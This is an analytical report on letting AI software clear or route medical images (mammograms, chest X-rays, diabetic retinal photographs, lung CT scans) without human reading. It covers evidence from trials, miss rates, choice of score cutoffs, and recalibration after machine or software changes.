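A hospital that used Transpara today to clear mammograms without a person reading them would be in a weaker position than one using Vara's certified mode. Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint, warns that the software's analysis should not be the only basis for decisions about patients, so ScreenPoint could argue that the hospital had ignored the instructions.

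### What women should know

The women in AITIC gave informed consent to a study in which two radiologists would still read their mammograms, so their willingness to take part is weak evidence of whether women would accept having no person read them.

Data protection law may give women a choice about whether a computer alone reads their mammograms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they significantly affect someone. The conditions are stricter for health data, but explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest can meet them. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general rule but kept restrictions on decisions that use health data. Telling a woman that she needs no further tests probably counts as a significant decision, particularly if she has cancer, though a screening programme would want legal advice.

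Whatever the law requires, an honest result letter would tell the woman that software cleared her mammogram and no person looked at it. It would also tell her to see a doctor about any new symptom, as letters after human reading should. If women can ask for a human reading, the programme has to keep enough radiologists to provide it, and each request reduces the saving.

### The disagreement over unread mammograms

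Supporters mostly cite the shortage of radiologists. Bahl suggests radiologists could spend less time on normal mammograms and more on difficult cases and on patients. In March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, went further and proposed that AI read first and radiologists step in only when something looks abnormal, according to Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work* (2026). TechSpot quotes him as saying this could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it.

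Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health services, called that suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS: Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists*. AITIC is also poor evidence for Katz's plan because two radiologists with AI support read every higher-scoring examination in Córdoba, whereas an American hospital would normally have one radiologist read them.

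The strongest argument for clearing low-scoring mammograms unread is that radiologists find so few cancers in them. Two radiologists made 39,834 readings in this group to find 11 cancers, or about 3,600 readings per cancer. At Norway's median of 25 seconds per reading, that is 25 hours of reading for each cancer, compared with about 2 hours for double reading overall. Reading these mammograms also leads to needless recalls. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled about 95 women for each cancer they found among mammograms tagged normal.

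Still, 25 hours is a reasonable time to spend on finding a cancer earlier, and a programme can choose to spend only part of it. ScreenPoint reports that 91% of the missed cancers, which fits 10 of the 11, had been spotted by only one of the two unaided radiologists. A single radiologist would therefore have found about 6 of the 11 on average, with half the readings. MASAI used roughly this arrangement for low scores, although a radiologist who knows that the score is low may find fewer. A programme that can spare one reader has little reason to leave these mammograms unread. If a programme can't, the realistic alternative to leaving them unread may be longer delays or fewer invitations, which could easily lead to more than 1 missed cancer per 1,800 women.

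## Dividing the work on chest X-rays, eye photographs and lung scans

Mammography suits routing better than most of medicine because readers look for one uncommon disease that a biopsy can confirm. A chest X-ray can show dozens of abnormalities, many of them trivial, and often no later test shows who was right. Photographs used to check for diabetic eye disease are more like mammograms. Lung cancer screening depends on measuring small spots, most of which are harmless.

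### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK were waiting more than 30 days for a report. One proposal is to let software report the normal chest X-rays and send only the rest to radiologists.

The software usually starts out as a tool for finding particular abnormalities. It scores each one, takes the highest score as the score for the whole X-ray, and calls the X-ray normal if that score is below a cutoff. The more abnormalities it looks for, the fewer healthy patients it can clear. Suppose that each abnormality on its list causes a false alarm in 2% of healthy patients, independently of the others. With 10 abnormalities, the software would clear 82% of healthy patients. With 85, it would clear 18%. (Real false alarms overlap, so the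 drop would be smaller.)

A short list of abnormalities has the opposite problem, because the AI can treat an X-ray as normal when its abnormality isn't on the list. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, tested a product that looks for ten abnormalities on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. At a cautious cutoff, it cleared 314 as normal, including four that radiologists had graded as urgent. Three were doubtful, but the fourth showed a mass at the root of the lung, which a CT scan confirmed. The product may have missed the mass because it checks only the upper part of the space between the lungs for widening.

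### What counts as normal

Nash and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. In the Dutch study, 29% of the X-rays showed no abnormality, and another 20% showed only things that needed no action, such as a medical device or calcium in the aorta. Counting the second group as normal would raise the share that software could in principle clear from 29% to 49%.

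What a normal X-ray means also depends on the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist who has read the referral can recommend the scan, but software that is given only the image has no information about the patient's smoking or symptoms.

### How many X-rays, and how many misses

The best recent evidence from hospitals comes from a silent trial, in which the AI ran without affecting anyone's care. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product for a year at five NHS sites and had experts review the X-rays where its result differed from the radiologist's report. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, a much larger study of preventive check-ups in Moscow, Vasilev tested three products set for maximum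 sensitivity.

| | X-rays | Cleared by AI | Serious misses | Misses per cleared X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 314 (19%) | 4 | 1 in 79 |
| Five NHS sites | 63,083 | 12,422 (20%) | 31 | 1 in 400 |
| Moscow check-ups | 575,549 | about 315,000 (55%) | about 290 | 1 in 1,100 |

Both of the larger studies report a miss rate of 0.05%. This looks better than the figures in the last column because it is the share of misses among all the X-rays, including those that would still go to a radiologist. For a patient whose X-ray nobody has read, the relevant rate is the one among cleared X-rays, which was 0.25% at the NHS sites.

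An older British result needs the same correction. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) found that software had wrongly cleared 0.77% of X-rays ordered by family doctors, and that none of these errors was clinically significant. The software cleared roughly 930 X-rays and was wrong on 36 of them, or about 4%. At the rate of serious misses in the later NHS trial, 930 cleared X-rays would include about two, so finding none was encouraging but could easily have been luck.

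The share of X-rays that software clears depends mostly on who is being X-rayed. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which this share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, and found that the difference between hospital patients and the general population explained much of the variation in accuracy. The 99.8% comes from an Indian study in which almost everyone was healthy, so the software could clear nearly all the X-rays even though it missed a third of the abnormal ones (1,011 of 3,033).

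The review rates the evidence as low certainty but concludes that the technology is ready for clinical use. Some caution is reasonable because the reviewers also ran the Moscow study, which they treat as the benchmark. Their table lists no false alarms among the roughly 260,000 X-rays that the AI sent to radiologists in Moscow. No real test is that accurate, so the study probably counted every X-ray that the AI called abnormal as abnormal.

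The Moscow team also proposes running two independent products on every X-ray and sending it to a radiologist if either finds something. They expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors and cut costs by 40%, compared with 44% for one product. Eliminating those errors would require that the two products never miss the same thing.

### Comparing the AI's misses with radiologists' own

Radiologists miss abnormalities too. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) compared their misses with an AI's on X-rays of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists found something worth reporting on 1,231 of the X-rays, and the original reports had missed 158 of these. The researchers then set the AI to miss the same number. A radiologist graded the misses without knowing which were the AI's, and rated 27 of the AI's as critical,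 compared with 14 of the radiologists'.

Louis Lind Plesner, who led the study, suggested in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) that radiologists consider the patient's situation when they interpret an image, which the AI doesn't do. An AI that works alone must therefore miss fewer abnormalities than radiologists to be as safe. In this study, the AI needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% to make no more critical misses than radiologists did. At 98%, it could still clear about a fifth of all the X-rays.

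Plesner described this as a lower rate of clinically relevant errors than current practice. The comparison between the AI and the radiologists is fair, but it doesn't show that patients would be safer under the scheme. Radiologists would still read the X-rays that the AI had not cleared, and would still miss what they miss in them now. The AI would add to those misses by clearing abnormal X-rays that a radiologist would have caught. So leaving X-rays unread can only increase the total number of misses, unless radiologists get better at reading the remaining ones.

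The NHS trial gives an idea of the increase, because its 31 serious misses came from disagreements with radiologists' reports. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, a 2024 study, used software to search 25,104 reported X-rays for omissions and confirmed 47 that mattered. At that rate, radiologists would have made about 118 such omissions in the NHS trial, so 31 more would be an increase of about a quarter. But in the Danish study, where specialists re-examined every X-ray, reports had missed a critical or significant finding in 3% of patients. Compared with that rate, 31 looks tiny, although an equally thorough search would surely have found more misses by the AI too.

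It is unclear whether radiologists would read the remaining X-rays better. Nash and colleagues worry that a workload without easy cases would be more tiring, and that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may lose their sense of what normal looks like. Trainees would have fewer chances to learn this. The AI's flags may not help much either. In the NHS trial, the AI flagged 80% of X-rays as abnormal, and radiologists judged 43% of those to be normal. This kind of routing gives radiologists fewer X-rays to read, but they still see many false alarms unless the hospital hides the flags.

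Schalekamp and colleagues calculated that their cautious cutoff would remove 15% of all chest X-rays, a total that includes the bedside and children's X-rays that the AI did not analyse. The share of labour saved would also be smaller than 15%, because normal X-rays are the quickest to read. Europe has certified one product to report normal chest X-rays without a person, and the imaging company Sectra (2026) has since bought its maker, the Lithuanian company Oxipit. In Britain a person must still sign every report, much as with mammograms.

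### Eye photographs in diabetes

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Screening programmes photograph patients' retinas regularly, and trained graders look for damage serious enough to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Software can take over all or part of this grading. In the fully automated design, every patient the software flags goes to a specialist. In the semi-automated design, graders check the flagged photographs first and refer only the patients whose damage they confirm. In both designs, nobody checks the photographs that the software clears.

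In 2017, *Action on diabetic macular oedema* discussed a semi-automated design, with software as a first filter before human graders. The main cost comparison comes from Singapore's national programme. According to a 2023 review, *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening*, Xie and colleagues estimated a yearly cost per patient of $77 with human grading, $66 with full automation and $62 with the semi-automated design. The number of patients referred did not differ significantly.

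Adding human graders makes the scheme cheaper because checking a photograph costs far less than an unnecessary specialist visit. Suppose 1,000 people attend and 100 need referral. The software flags 90 of those 100, along with 135 of the 900 who don't. Checking these 225 photographs at $10 each costs $2,250. If the graders correctly dismiss 108 of the false alarms, and a specialist visit costs $100, they save $10,800 on specialist visits.

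At these invented prices, and with graders who dismiss 80% of false alarms, full automation is cheaper only if the software's specificity is above 98.6%. Xie and colleagues likewise found that the automated model's specificity affected the cost difference most. Their comparison is now several years old, and a more specific product could make full automation the cheaper design, so a programme choosing between the two should repeat the calculation with its own software and prices.

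The check can also lose true cases. If graders wrongly dismiss 5 of the 90 that the software flagged, the programme is left with 85, and the graders can't recover the 10 that the software cleared. Automation bias would do less harm here than in mammography, because a grader who trusts every flag sends too many people to a specialist but misses nobody the software flagged. The opposite bias, in which a long run of false alarms makes graders too quick to dismiss the next flag, matters more.

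Diabetic retinopathy has a good reference test, in which a specialist dilates the pupils and examines the whole retina, but studies often use human graders as the reference instead. *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography* found wide disagreement among graders in Singapore, especially among those who were not eye doctors. Software that disagrees with one grader in such a study may therefore agree with another.

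### Lung scans with AI as the first reader

People at high risk of lung cancer can have regular low-dose CT scans, which use X-rays to build a three-dimensional image of the lungs. Radiologists look for nodules, small spots in the lung. Most guidelines base the next step on nodule size, as *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* explains, and readers' measurements vary. A large nodule may need tests at once, while an intermediate one usually needs a later scan to check for growth. In a large Dutch–Belgian trial, 9.2% of scans were in this indeterminate group.

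AI can mark nodules while the radiologist reads the scan or check it afterwards, but neither saves the radiologist much reading. *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* points out that the largest saving comes from having AI read first and radiologists review only the findings it flags as significant. No radiologist would then see a nodule that the AI missed.

In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, published in 2026, researchers ran a Siemens product on the first scans of 990 high-risk women. It correctly classed 489 as negative, so radiologists might have skipped about half of the scans. But it missed a positive or intermediate nodule in 23 women and put another six in too low a category, so its sensitivity was 86%. About 1 in 20 of the women it cleared should have had some follow-up under the study's rules.

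None of the women treated for lung cancer during the study was among those 29. The researchers also reclassified the 29 under newer European criteria, and all of them counted as negative, which lowered the miss rate from 14% to zero with the same software and scans. This reclassification is fairly reasonable, because a nodule that doesn't need follow-up isn't worth finding. However, the newer criteria would presumably also turn some of the AI's correct positives into false alarms, which matters for judging how much reading it could save.

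The study is too small to show that the scheme is safe. If 15 of the women had cancer, for example, the scheme could miss none of them and still have a true miss rate of up to 18%.

The result may not carry over to ordinary hospital scans either. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* describes a test on 102 routine scans with thick slices, in which radiologists found 90–94% of nodules and two commercial products found 80–89%. The products raised between five and eight false alarms per scan. At that rate, software can clear almost no scans unless a size limit removes most of the false alarms. An October 2026 review, *Pulmonary nodules*, still describes nodule detection software as better suited to supporting radiologists than to replacing their judgement.

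### Language models that refer uncertain cases

Unlike the systems described so far, which produce scores, a language model produces text, so a hospital that wants it to defer must first find a way to measure its confidence. The hospital can ask the model how sure it is, or use the probabilities that the model gives to the words in its answer. *Answer or Defer?* notes that for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be the more accurate of the two. But it is often too high, and it can depend more on how committed the model is to an answer than on whether the answer is right.

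*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) tests another measure in a system that recommends epilepsy medication and refers uncertain cases to a specialist. The system goes through a series of prompts (the written instructions that steer the model) as it learns, and it estimates its uncertainty from that series. The idea is presumably that a recommendation deserves less trust if it changes from one prompt to the next. The researchers tested whether this signal could identify cases for specialist review, and they don't claim that it guarantees an error rate for future patients. This is useful early work, but it falls far short of the kind of evidence that MASAI provides.

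Any measure of confidence can fail when a model moves to a new clinic. Suppose that half the patients in a test have a disease, and that 90% of those to whom the model gives a 90% probability of disease do have it. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the same evidence should give a probability of only 32%. If the model still reports 90%, a rule that defers to a clinician below 80% will leave these cases to the model, which will be wrong about most of them.

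Passing uncertain cases to a larger model instead of a person may not help. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Fanconi and van der Schaar in which doing so based on the same confidence signal gave no better value for money on medical questions. It might be more promising for the model to ask for the missing information before it decides or defers, which *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) examines.

### Which conditions make routing easier

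| | What the reader looks for | Independent check | Usual cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | One disease | Biopsy, or a later cancer | A delayed cancer diagnosis |
| Hospital chest X-rays | Dozens of findings | Often only another radiologist's opinion | Anything from nothing to an emergency |
| Diabetic eye photographs | One disease | Full eye examination | Later treatment, possibly lost sight |
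| Lung screening scans | Nodules above a certain size | Repeat scan or biopsy | A lost follow-up scan, occasionally a delayed cancer diagnosis |
| Epilepsy medication | The best of several drugs | None for the drugs not tried | Seizures or side effects |

Routing is much easier with a single target, because a hospital can choose one cutoff and say in advance how much harm a miss would do. Narrowing the task can also make AI more competitive on chest X-rays. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* looked back at Japanese screening X-rays that at least one of two human readers had suspected of showing lung cancer. Three AI models detected 62.5–77.3% of the abnormalities, compared with 59.3% for the first human readers. If one of the models replaced the first reader, a second person would still look at the X-ray. Tuberculosis screening also benefits from a narrow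 target, but it overlooks other diseases.

The reference test probably matters even more. Without one, a hospital can see that the AI and its clinicians disagree but not who is right, so a learned router can do little more than reproduce the judgments of whoever set the standard. This is the main difficulty with using deferral for treatment choices, because nobody can find out whether a different epilepsy drug, for example, would have suited the same patient better.

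When a disease is rare, software can spare clinicians more reading, but its misses are harder to find. If 1% of patients have the disease, software with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 50% would clear about half of all patients, and about 1 in 2,500 of those cleared would have the disease. If 60% have something abnormal, as in the Danish hospitals, it would clear only about a fifth, and about 1 in 18 of those would have an abnormality. To find ten misses, an auditor would have to re-read about 25,000 cleared images at the 1% rate, but only about 180 at the 60% rate.

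Of the three imaging tasks, diabetic eye screening is the easiest to route and hospital chest X-rays are the hardest. A hospital that wants to leave some chest X-rays unread could start with outpatients, who are more often healthy. In an earlier study by Plesner's group, the AI could clear 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays, according to RSNA, compared with 7.8% of all X-rays.

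## Setting and resetting the score cutoffs

The cutoff affects both how much reading a scheme saves and how much disease it misses. Manufacturers supply default cutoffs, but these may perform differently on a programme's own machines and patients, and an update can suddenly make them unsuitable. A programme therefore has to decide what the cutoff should achieve, find the score that achieves it, and keep checking that it still does.

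### Three aims and three cutoffs

Suppose an AI scores mammograms from 0 to 100, and a programme wants to leave every mammogram below the cutoff unread. In an invented set of 100,000 examinations, double reading would find 500 cancers.

| Cutoff | Examinations below it | Cancers missed | Needless recalls avoided | Radiologist hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50,000 | 5 | 300 | 1,967 |
| 18 | 60,000 | 10 | 400 | 2,400 |
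| 27 | 70,000 | 20 | 550 | 2,883 |
| 40 | 80,000 | 40 | 800 | 3,467 |
| 61 | 90,000 | 90 | 1,200 | 4,200 |

The hours are based on allowances that Hovda and colleagues used for Norway, one minute per reading and one hour per recall. (Consensus meetings, at about 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time each, would add a little.)

The simplest aim is to remove a fixed share of examinations:

share of examinations scoring below the cutoff = chosen share

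If the programme wants to remove 70% of cases, the cutoff is 27. This calculation is easy because it needs no information about who has cancer, but for the same reason it offers no protection against missed cancers.

A second aim is to limit missed cancers. The programme takes the highest cutoff for which:

cancers scoring below the cutoff ÷ all cancers that double reading would find ≤ chosen ceiling

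With a ceiling of 1%, the programme can miss at most 5 of the 500 cancers, so the cutoff is 12.

The third aim is the lowest expected cost, where the programme chooses the cutoff that minimises:

cost = *r* × readings + *f* × needless recalls + *m* × missed cancers

Let *r* be one minute and *f* one hour, and suppose the programme would spend up to 60 hours of radiologists' time to avoid missing one cancer, so *m* is 60 hours. Subtracting 60 hours per missed cancer from the hours saved leaves 1,667 hours at a cutoff of 12, 1,800 at 18, 1,683 at 27 and 1,067 at 40, so the best cutoff is 18.

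The first two aims also imply a trade-off between missed cancers and hours saved, but they don't state it. Raising the cutoff from 18 to 27 saves 483 hours and misses 10 more cancers, so a programme that requires removing 70% of examinations is accepting one more missed cancer for every 48 hours saved. The programme with the 1% ceiling is turning down a saving of 87 hours for each additional missed cancer. These figures are worth working out even if the programme has already settled on a share or a ceiling.

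No formula gives *m*. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* takes the wide range of recall rates between countries as a sign that they disagree about how many false alarms one more cancer is worth. Its Dutch estimates imply that the last cancers found there each took about 14 needless recalls to find, and that the next ones would each take about 33. If Dutch practice reflects a deliberate choice, and a needless recall counts as one hour, *m* lies between 14 and 33 hours. In the invented set, 14 hours would put the cutoff at 61 and 33 hours would put it at 27.

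A ceiling on missed cancers should be a share of all the cancers. Cancer is rare even before the mammograms are sorted, so a cutoff can miss many of the cancers and still miss few per unread examination. The cutoff of 61, for example, misses 90 of the 500 cancers but satisfies a ceiling of 1 missed cancer per 1,000 unread examinations.

Researchers often use another rule, the Youden index, which sets the cutoff where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied it to 22,673 Swiss mammograms, 130 of them from women with cancer. Using the rule on this sample means treating one missed cancer as being as bad as 173 false alarms. That ratio may be defensible, but it comes from the proportion of cancers in the sample, not from a decision about how to weigh the two errors.

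If one radiologist still reads the low-scoring mammograms, as in MASAI, the same formulas apply, except that each mammogram below the cutoff saves one reading instead of two, and a cancer counts as missed only if that radiologist overlooks it. The second change usually has the larger effect, so the cutoff can be higher.

### Why local data are thin

The invented table assumes that the programme knows how many cancers lie below each cutoff. A real programme has to estimate this from few cases. Suppose it checks 3,000 low-scoring examinations and finds no cancer. If the true rate were 1 per 1,000, a sample of that size would contain no cancer about 5% of the time, so the programme can't rule that rate out. (In general, finding no cancer in *n* examinations is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/*n*.) At the cutoff of 18, a rate of 1 per 1,000 would mean 60 missed cancers instead of 10.

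Showing that a cutoff misses less than 1% of cancers requires a sample of about 300 cancers, none of which score below the cutoff. The average Norwegian breast centre performed 15,445 screening examinations in 2024, according to Hovda and colleagues. At the national detection rate, such a centre would need about three years to collect 300 cancers.

A programme needs to process only a sample of the healthy women's images. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) used 867 examinations from women with cancer and 4,334 from healthy women, all from 2017, and gave each healthy examination about nine times the weight. The resulting estimates of accuracy closely matched those from all of that year's roughly 40,900 examinations. Sampling saves storage and computing, but it doesn't reduce the number of cancer cases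 needed. Most services can find that many only by pooling several years or several sites, and then some of the images will come from machines they no longer use.

### Cancers below the line in past studies

Early simulations included more cancers than most single services see, and their results looked encouraging. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019) tested an early version of this approach. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* reports that a cautious cutoff removed 17% of the workload and 1% of the examinations with cancer.

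Dembrower and colleagues tested much higher cutoffs in 2020, using a different product on the mammograms of 7,364 Swedish women. Ridley reports in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* that if nobody had read the lowest-scoring 60%, the programme would have missed none of the cancers found at screening. At 70% it would have missed 0.3%, and at 80%, 2.6%. These percentages fit 0, 1 and 9 of 347 cancers. Missing none of 347 is still consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 1%.

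In 2021, Raya-Povedano and colleagues simulated the scheme later tested in the Córdoba trial, using examinations from 15,987 women. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* reports that workload fell by 71.5% with ordinary mammograms and 72.4% with tomosynthesis, and that sensitivity was non-inferior. But the simulation also automatically recalled women whose examinations the AI rated highly suspicious when radiologists did not. The extra cancers found this way could offset cancers missed in the unread examinations, so the overall sensitivity is weak evidence of how safe the lower cutoff was.

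Later studies allow a more direct comparison:

| | Share of examinations below the cutoff | Share of screen-detected cancers below it |
|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues, simulation | 60% | 0% |
| Dembrower and colleagues, simulation | 70% | 0.3% |
| Norwegian tomosynthesis study, simulation | about 70% | 2.7% |
| PRAIM, tagged normal but read | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| Córdoba trial, cleared unread in one strategy | 63.6% | 5.6% |

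The PRAIM figure is 45 of 2,881 cancers, or 1.6%. It rises to 2.1% in the control group, where radiologists had mostly read without seeing the tags. In one scheme that de Vries and colleagues simulated in Aberdeen, AI replaced the second reader when it and the first reader both cleared the woman. The scheme cut the workload by 37% and kept all 106 cancers that routine reading had found. With a sample that small, losing no cancers is still compatible with a true loss rate of nearly 3%.

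At broadly similar shares, the loss ranged from nothing to more than one cancer in twenty. Some of this variation is chance, and the products, machines and women also differed. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found similar variation in 14 studies of AI reading alone. They measured how often the AI scored a mammogram with cancer higher than one without. The average was 89%, but the plausible range for a new programme was 73% to 96%. They conclude that a programme can't rely on the average and has to test the AI on its own images.

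### Intended shares and observed shares

Even the share of examinations below a cutoff, which needs no cancer data, missed its target in all three of the main studies.

| | Intended | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, scored 10 and read twice | about 10% | 7.2% | about 1,500 fewer second readings |
| Córdoba, scored 1 to 7 and cleared unread | about 70% | 63.6% | about 4,000 more readings |
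| PRAIM, tagged normal | about 60% | 56.7% | about 15,000 fewer tags |

In MASAI, fewer than a tenth of women were in the top group, which saved work but reduced protection. With a full tenth, readings would have fallen by about 42.8% instead of 44.2%. The 1,500 women who lost a second reader had scores just below the cutoff, where a second reader would be most likely to find something. MASAI's results already include any harm from this. A hospital that copies the scheme and gets 10% in its top group will save slightly less work than MASAI did and should be slightly safer.

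Córdoba's gap had the opposite effect. Radiologists read nearly 2,000 examinations that a true 70% cutoff would have left unread, so the AI strategy took about a fifth more readings than that cutoff would have. At the average rate in the unread group, those examinations would have contained one missed cancer, and probably more because they had the most suspicious of the low scores. The local simulation had predicted a reduction of about 72%, but it used version 1.6 of Transpara and the trial used version 1.7, according to Allegretto. The trial's reduction was still larger than the 50% predicted in its registration, as listed by ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

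PRAIM's gap led to no extra readings because the tags weren't final. If they had been, radiologists would have had about 30,000 (8%) more readings than planned.

PRAIM also shows why a programme has to calculate the share of normal tags from every examination the software scores. Eisemann and colleagues report that 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group had a normal tag, almost exactly the target, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The difference arose because radiologists tended to read tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer. Anyone checking only the examinations read with AI would have concluded that the cutoff was working as intended.

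### What makes scores shift

A cutoff may stop working because the images change. The clearest measured case comes from Aberdeen, where an evaluation ran Kheiron's AI, Mia, on mammograms from 2016 to 2019. During that time, the manufacturer upgraded the mammography machines' software, while the AI and its cutoff stayed the same. The AI would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women in any month before the upgrade, and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The human readers' recall rate barely changed.

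Four machines received the software upgrade at different times, and each time the AI's recall rate on that machine jumped. In a routing scheme, the number of women sent to a second reader could have tripled within a day, but somebody would have noticed. An update that lowered scores would be more dangerous, because suspicious mammograms would move to the route with fewer readers and the only visible sign would be a welcome drop in workload.

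A small change in the images can have a large effect partly because of how the software calculates its score. In Transpara, according to *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, the score for the whole examination depends on the most suspicious finding in any view. New image processing that sharpens one harmless speck may therefore raise the score. Transpara adjusts image brightness to remove differences between manufacturers, but such adjustments don't guarantee that scores mean the same thing on every machine.

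Blum and colleagues measured those differences in a Swiss study of another product, which its maker had licensed for all three machines in use. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. After adjustment for age, breast density and screening history, the average score on Philips machines was still about 10 points lower. A single cutoff of 23 flagged 23.5% of Siemens mammograms but only 5.0% of Philips mammograms. The best cutoffs were 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips.

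Schurz and colleagues tested three AI products on Swedish mammograms, and all three did better on Philips images than on GE ones, so Philips machines are not generally unsuitable for AI. They also found differences between two Swedish regions that both used GE machines and screened similar women, probably because the models and software versions differed. A newer model from the same manufacturer can change the results. In British data, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one Hologic model and 6.3% on its predecessor.

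The mix of women screened also affects how a cutoff performs. The three Swedish products did worse on younger women. When Schurz and colleagues set the cutoff using only women in their forties and applied it to everyone, false positives rose by between 130% and 232%. A cutoff set on women aged 70 to 74 instead lowered detection by 2% to 9%. A programme that starts inviting younger women should therefore expect its old cutoff to perform differently.

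Changes in screening history are harder to detect from the scores. Routine screening in Aberdeen found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women in 2023, compared with 8.0 in the earlier evaluation. De Vries and colleagues suggest that pandemic delays may have contributed. A longer gap between screens gives more cancers time to develop. The share of women scoring below the cutoff might hardly change, but more of those women could have cancer.

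### Matching percentiles

The quickest way to recalibrate is to move the cutoff so that the same share of examinations falls below it as before. Suppose a programme uses a cutoff of 18, with 60% of examinations below it, and after a machine upgrade only 45% score below 18. The programme collects recent scores from that machine, finds the score that 60% of them fall below, say 26, and makes that the new cutoff. With 5,000 examinations, the margin of error on the share is about 1.4 percentage points, so a busy service could finish in a few weeks without waiting for diagnoses.

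The method assumes that the upgrade changed the scores but roughly preserved their order, and that the women being screened are similar to those screened before. If the programme has started inviting a group with more cancer, matching percentiles will still put 60% of examinations below the cutoff, but those examinations will include more cancers.

Resetting the cutoff also fails if the AI has become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. This seems to be the problem with the Philips machines in Switzerland. Lowering the cutoff from 23 to 16 raised the AI's sensitivity there from 66% to 77%, but double reading had reached 94%. Changing the cutoff can't fix a poor ranking of cases, and Blum and colleagues say that a programme may have to stop using the AI on such a machine. The 77% is probably an overestimate, because there were too few cancers to split the data, so the cutoff was chosen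 and tested on the same cases.

### Refitting to outcomes

The alternative is to repeat the original calculation with newer examinations whose outcomes are known. This can detect whether the AI has become worse at ranking cases, as well as whether its scores have shifted. It is slower, and it can produce badly wrong cutoffs if the examinations don't match the ones the programme now performs.

Schurz and colleagues chose cutoffs on deliberately unsuitable data, then applied them to a representative set. They intended each cutoff to match the detection rate of double reading.

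| Cutoff set on | Applied to | Change in detection | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips images | GE images | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE images | Philips images | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Recent cancers, older healthy examinations | All years | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |
| Older cancers, recent healthy examinations | All years | −3% to +1% | −13% to +6% |

The ranges cover the three products. The first row is the worst for patients, since the programme would miss up to a third of the cancers it expected to find. The last two rows describe a mistake that is easy to make. Because cancers are scarce, a programme may collect examinations with cancer from every available year but take the healthy ones from whichever year is convenient. If the machines changed between those years, the calculation will partly measure the difference between machines.

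Follow-up also has to be long enough. In the Swedish data, radiologists had caught 93% of the cancers diagnosed within 12 months of a mammogram but only 54% of those diagnosed within 36 months. If a programme requires the AI to match 93%, it will have to lower the cutoff so far that false alarms multiply. Schurz and colleagues found that 36 months of follow-up allowed a fair comparison between the AI and the radiologists.

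A cutoff refitted to outcomes may already be out of date, because three years is a long time for a mammography machine to go without an update. Kelly and colleagues had this problem when they set cutoffs for two London services on data from about 2016 and used them in late 2023. By then the services had newer machines, and human readers at one of them were less likely to recall women.

What a programme should do first depends on what has changed:

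| Change | First step | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the AI | Run it on stored images with known outcomes and refit the cutoff | Check the share on new images |
| New machine, or new machine software | Match percentiles on recent images from that machine | Refit when outcomes are known |
| Different ages invited, or a longer gap between screens | Refit using stored images from similar women, if there are enough | Follow the new group separately |

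A new version of the AI is the easiest case because the programme can run both versions on the same images. It can't make the same comparison when an imaging machine is upgraded, because it can't image past patients again on the upgraded machine. De Vries and colleagues suggest that realistic breast phantoms, test objects that imitate a breast, could help monitor AI after such changes. Comparing the AI's scores for a phantom before and after an upgrade would give an early warning, though it couldn't show how the AI now ranks real cancers.

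Separate cutoffs for each machine can work well. In Switzerland they reduced the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%, while the AI flagged 101 of the 115 screen-detected cancers, up from 99. However, a score of 25 then means something different depending on where the woman was screened, which could mislead radiologists who see the score.

### What to watch, and for how long

| When | What to track | What it can reveal |
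|---|---|---|
| Every week | Examinations without a score; median score and share on each route, by machine and software version | Technical faults and large shifts |
| Every quarter | Consensus meetings, recalls and cancers found, by route | Changes in how readers respond, and large falls in detection |
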